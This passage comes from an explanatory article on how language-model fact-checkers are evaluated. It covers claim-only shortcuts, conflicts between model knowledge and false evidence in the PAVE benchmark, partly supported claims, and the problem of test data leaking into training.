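| Invented names in place of real ones | Stays high | Falls to about 50% | Probably falls |
| New claims about the same facts, written under the same instructions | Stays high | Stays high | Falls to about 50% |
| Same claims, reworded without the phrases | Falls to about 50% | Stays high | May fall |

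No single change separates all three, and real models probably mix them, so a researcher needs at least two.

Claims about recent events are imperfect test items because a model can sometimes predict the events. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* cites a claim that Everton would play their last match at Goodison Park on May 18, 2025. GPT-4o-mini gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023 but still rated the claim plausible, based on the club's planned move and the usual end of the English season. The researchers call this a hallucination, though it could equally be called a sensible forecast. The right answer came from neither the claim's wording nor recall of the event. Match results and exact figures are safer test material than scheduled events.

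Invented names avoid this problem. "Dorrin Vale did not play for the Kessock Rovers" keeps the give-away phrase, but the model has no facts about Vale to recall. However, the model may still favour one label when it guesses. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, given statements about medical indications that were neither true nor false, labelled 58% false, 21% true and only 20% neither. If most of the claims in a test were refuted, this tendency to answer "false" would by itself lift the model's score above 50%. The labels therefore have to be balanced after the names are changed.

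### Judging claims without evidence on purpose

Some researchers aim for a high claim-only score. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) define a task in which a method scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true, using only the knowledge stored in a language model. They compared 18 methods on three models and nine datasets. Methods that use the model's internal activations often did better than those that use the probabilities it assigns to words. Their own method, INTRA, trains a simple classifier on the activations in each of the model's middle layers and combines the results into one score.

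A classifier of this kind learns from labelled claims, so it could learn give-away phrases as BERT did. The nine datasets include AVeriTeC and X-FACT, where much simpler claim-only models also beat guessing. Vazhentsev and colleagues focus on how well methods work on kinds of claims absent from their training data, which guards against learning patterns specific to one dataset but not patterns common to several.

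One of their datasets, built from PopQA, would allow a more direct check. PopQA records how often people view the Wikipedia page of each person or thing its questions mention. Accuracy that comes from knowledge should be lower for obscure subjects than for famous ones, whereas accuracy that comes from wording such as "did not" should be the same for both.

### When the evidence is false

Parametric knowledge causes a second difficulty on the symmetric set, where much of the evidence is false. A model given evidence that Magic Johnson played only for the Giants can judge the claim against that evidence or against its parametric knowledge. The table shows how each approach scores on the Magic Johnson group.

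| Claim | Evidence | Right label against the evidence | Right label if the task is truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not play for the Lakers | 13 seasons with the Lakers | Refuted | Refuted |
| He played for the Lakers | 13 seasons with the Lakers | Supported | Supported |
| He did not play for the Lakers | Only ever with the Giants | Supported | Refuted |
| He played for the Lakers | Only ever with the Giants | Refuted | Supported |

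A model that always follows the evidence scores 100% on the symmetric set and 50% on truth. A model that always follows its knowledge scores 50% on the symmetric set and 100% on truth. If a model follows the false evidence in a share q of cases and makes no other errors, its two accuracies are

against the evidence = 50% + q × 50%

truth = 100% − q × 50%

The two scores always add up to 150%, so such a model can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. Which behaviour is right depends on the use. Someone checking whether a summary matches its source wants the model to follow the source, even if the source is wrong. Someone checking a rumour against web pages doesn't want one false page to determine the verdict.

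The prompt must therefore specify the model's task, and many prompts leave it unclear. The prompt in *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) includes an instruction to decide from the evidence, but its answer options are "True", "False" and "Uncertain". Changing the answer words may not be enough to make the task clear. When PAVE's developers tried ten versions of a prompt on Mistral-7B, with pairs such as "true/false" and "support/refute", the model's answers hardly changed (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89). A clearer instruction would be to judge only whether the text supports the claim, even if the text seems wrong.

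### PAVE

PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), published in June 2026, is the benchmark behind the Everton example. It measures what models do when the evidence disagrees with their own answer. Its developers first ask a model about each claim several times without evidence. They count the model as confident if it gives the same verdict every time, and as uncertain otherwise. They then compare its verdicts with the correct label, which sorts the claims into four groups: confident and right, confident and wrong, uncertain and right, and uncertain and wrong.

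Next, the model receives evidence that conflicts with its answer. For claims it got right, this is the false evidence described earlier, which GPT-4o produced by altering real evidence, and for claims it got wrong, it is the real evidence. The claims come from PolitiFact, Snopes and Quantemp, a collection of claims about quantities.

The persistence rate is the share of right answers that the model keeps after seeing false evidence. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it puts right after seeing real evidence. The two combine into a margin:

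margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

The margin is positive if real evidence corrects the model more often than false evidence misleads it. The published figure adds the margin for confident answers to the margin for uncertain ones, so it can range from −2 to +2. For DeepSeek-V3, the figure is (0.408 + 0.717 − 1) + (0.670 + 0.441 − 1), or about 0.235.

| Model | Persistence, confident | Persistence, uncertain | Correction, confident | Correction, uncertain | Margin | Correction on new events |
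|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 67.0% | +0.235 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 48.5% | 43.7% | 60.0% | +0.085 | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.6% | −0.004 | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 60.8% | 29.8% | 47.4% | −0.115 | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 55.8% | 26.4% | 27.3% | −0.190 | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 25.3% | 24.7% | 57.6% | −0.521 | 56% |
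| Llama3-8B | 30.0% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% | −0.661 | 97% |

A model's accuracy without evidence is a poor predictor of how well it resists false evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B was right on 87.7% of the claims and DeepSeek-V3 on 64.2%. After seeing false evidence, Qwen3-32B still got 44.7% of all claims right, slightly below DeepSeek-V3's 45.1%. Qwen3-32B's persistence also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for confident answers, compared with 2 for DeepSeek-V3. Size seems to help within the Llama family, where Llama3-70B had a margin of +0.50.

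Adding the two margins gives uncertain answers as much weight as confident ones, although only 7% of DeepSeek-V3's answers and 4% of GPT-4o-mini's were uncertain. Weighting each margin by how often that type of answer occurs gives +0.14 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.33 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.36 for Llama3-8B (calculated). The best and worst models stay the same, but GPT-4o-mini is almost level with Llama3-8B.

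The ranking may also depend on the dataset. When the researchers repeated the test on 3,000 health claims with more than two labels, Llama3-8B's margin was −0.007, mainly because real evidence corrected 74% of its confident errors, compared with 31% in the main test. The quality of the evidence in the main test may explain the difference. Some of the published examples of real evidence are jumbled scraps of web text, while GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the original. A model might follow the false evidence more often because it is clearer.

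The last column of the table covers 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and is calculated from the error rates that remained after the models received evidence. The researchers kept only claims that the models had got wrong without evidence. Llama3-8B, the model with the worst margin, corrected 97% of these errors. But all these claims are true, so a model that answered "supported" whenever it received any evidence would correct 100%. High scores here may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "supported" rather than careful reading. This part of PAVE also can't serve as the claim-only test on recent events described above, because that test needs false claims too.

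PAVE rewards the opposite of what a symmetric test set rewards. A model that follows every text has a correction rate of 100%, a persistence rate of 0% and a margin of zero. A model that ignores every text has the reverse rates and also a margin of zero. On the symmetric set, the first model would score 100% and the second 50%. Only a model that can tell real evidence from false evidence gets a high margin, and that skill doesn't raise its score on the symmetric set.

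PAVE's rates also suggest how large a drop parametric knowledge could cause. DeepSeek-V3 abandoned a correct answer when shown false evidence in about 30% of cases. If it did the same on the symmetric set and made no other errors, it would have a calculated score of about 65%, close to BERT's result on the later version of the set, even though it would not have used any give-away phrases. Instructing the model to judge only against the text might raise the 30% rate considerably, which is another reason to state the task clearly.

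### Claims that are only partly supported

A language model can also use the evidence and still take a shortcut, by checking only the most prominent part of the claim. Suppose a trial report states that a drug lowered blood pressure in both age groups, by 5 points in older patients and 9 in younger ones. The claim "the drug lowered blood pressure in both groups, most of all in older patients" is false, but a model that checks only the first half will accept it. (This example is invented.)

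In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks can't reveal this shortcut. The false claims in those benchmarks usually change one prominent detail, such as a number or a name, so a model that checks only that detail gets them right. The researchers therefore built false claims in which the evidence supports the prominent part but not a less obvious part. GPT-5-mini sorted the evidence into directly stated facts, relations between those facts, and conclusions from those relations. It then corrupted one relation or conclusion and left the stated facts intact. After people removed ambiguous claims and any that turned out to be true, about 200 remained for each of three scientific datasets.

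The table shows the share of false claims that each model correctly rejected, first for ordinary false claims and then for partly supported ones.

| Model | Clinical trial reports | Scientific tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7% | 93.0 → 91.0% | 92.5 → 87.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7% | 92.0 → 82.5% | 84.5 → 73.4% |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8% | 88.0 → 77.0% | 87.8 → 63.4% |
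| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4% | 81.0 → 67.0% | 59.2 → 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9% | 89.0 → 74.0% | 87.3 → 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3% | 91.5 → 83.5% | 90.6 → 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2% | 92.5 → 89.5% | 94.8 → 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7% | 90.5 → 87.5% | 91.1 → 85.9% |

Accuracy fell in all 24 results. With 200 claims of each kind, a difference of less than about 5 or 6 points could be chance, so each of GPT-5.4's results is weak evidence on its own. The drops of 10 points or more are too large to be chance. The models with the smallest drops also tended to reject more claims of every kind. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 52.6% of the true claims and GPT-5.4 only 55.9%.

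Further experiments suggest that the models find the relevant facts but fail to combine them. Listing the stated facts in the prompt gave no consistent improvement, but adding the relations between them helped. Liu, Rao and colleagues also told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. The model then rejected more partly supported claims but also more true ones, so it became stricter without getting better at telling them apart.

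The symmetric set can't detect this weakness, because each FEVER claim states a single fact. In practice, partly supported claims are common. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up their own clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 supplied at least one genuine quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the rest were partly supported.

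### Scores on contrastive sets

Current frontier models seem to have no published scores on the symmetric set. A search of recent preprints found none for any language model released in 2025 or 2026. BERT's drop of about 28 points can't be used to estimate theirs, because BERT was trained on FEVER's claims and had far less knowledge to draw on. Their drop could be small, or large for reasons unrelated to wording.

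The same search found a few scores on VitaminC, all for small models. Dixit and Pandey report 88.76% for Qwen3-8B. A claim-only model can't do much better than 50% on VitaminC, so Qwen3-8B must have used the evidence, unless it had seen the test data. They also report 87.81% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the same figure appears elsewhere in the paper for a baseline described as "NLI-only", so it is unclear which system produced it.

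Qwen3-8B scored only 61.53% on FEVER, 27 points lower than on the debiased set, so its drop would be negative. This difference doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts, because the two datasets differ in much more than their cues. A useful comparison needs the same model, the same prompt and evidence supplied in the same way on both sets.

Dixit and Pandey's full system scored 99.78% on VitaminC, but they had trained its language model on the whole dataset, including the test set. Because of this test-data exposure, the score doesn't measure how well the system would do on new claims. Outsiders can't check the training data of most commercial models, and the symmetric set has been public since 2019, so a high score on it would need the same caution. New groups about invented people would avoid both exposure and the conflict with parametric knowledge.

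The way a language model gives its answer can also cause a drop in accuracy. The prompt for the symmetric set should rule out "not enough info", which is always wrong there, just as that label should be ruled out for older models.

Some systems also change the model's verdict afterwards. One system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model itself abstained, and in the other 18 the system's checking rules overturned its verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is "incapable" of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict, and the rules changed that to "not enough information". A model that relied on the give-away word "incapable" would have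 got this claim right. Anyone testing such a system for shortcuts should therefore save the model's reasoning and original verdict as well as the final answer.
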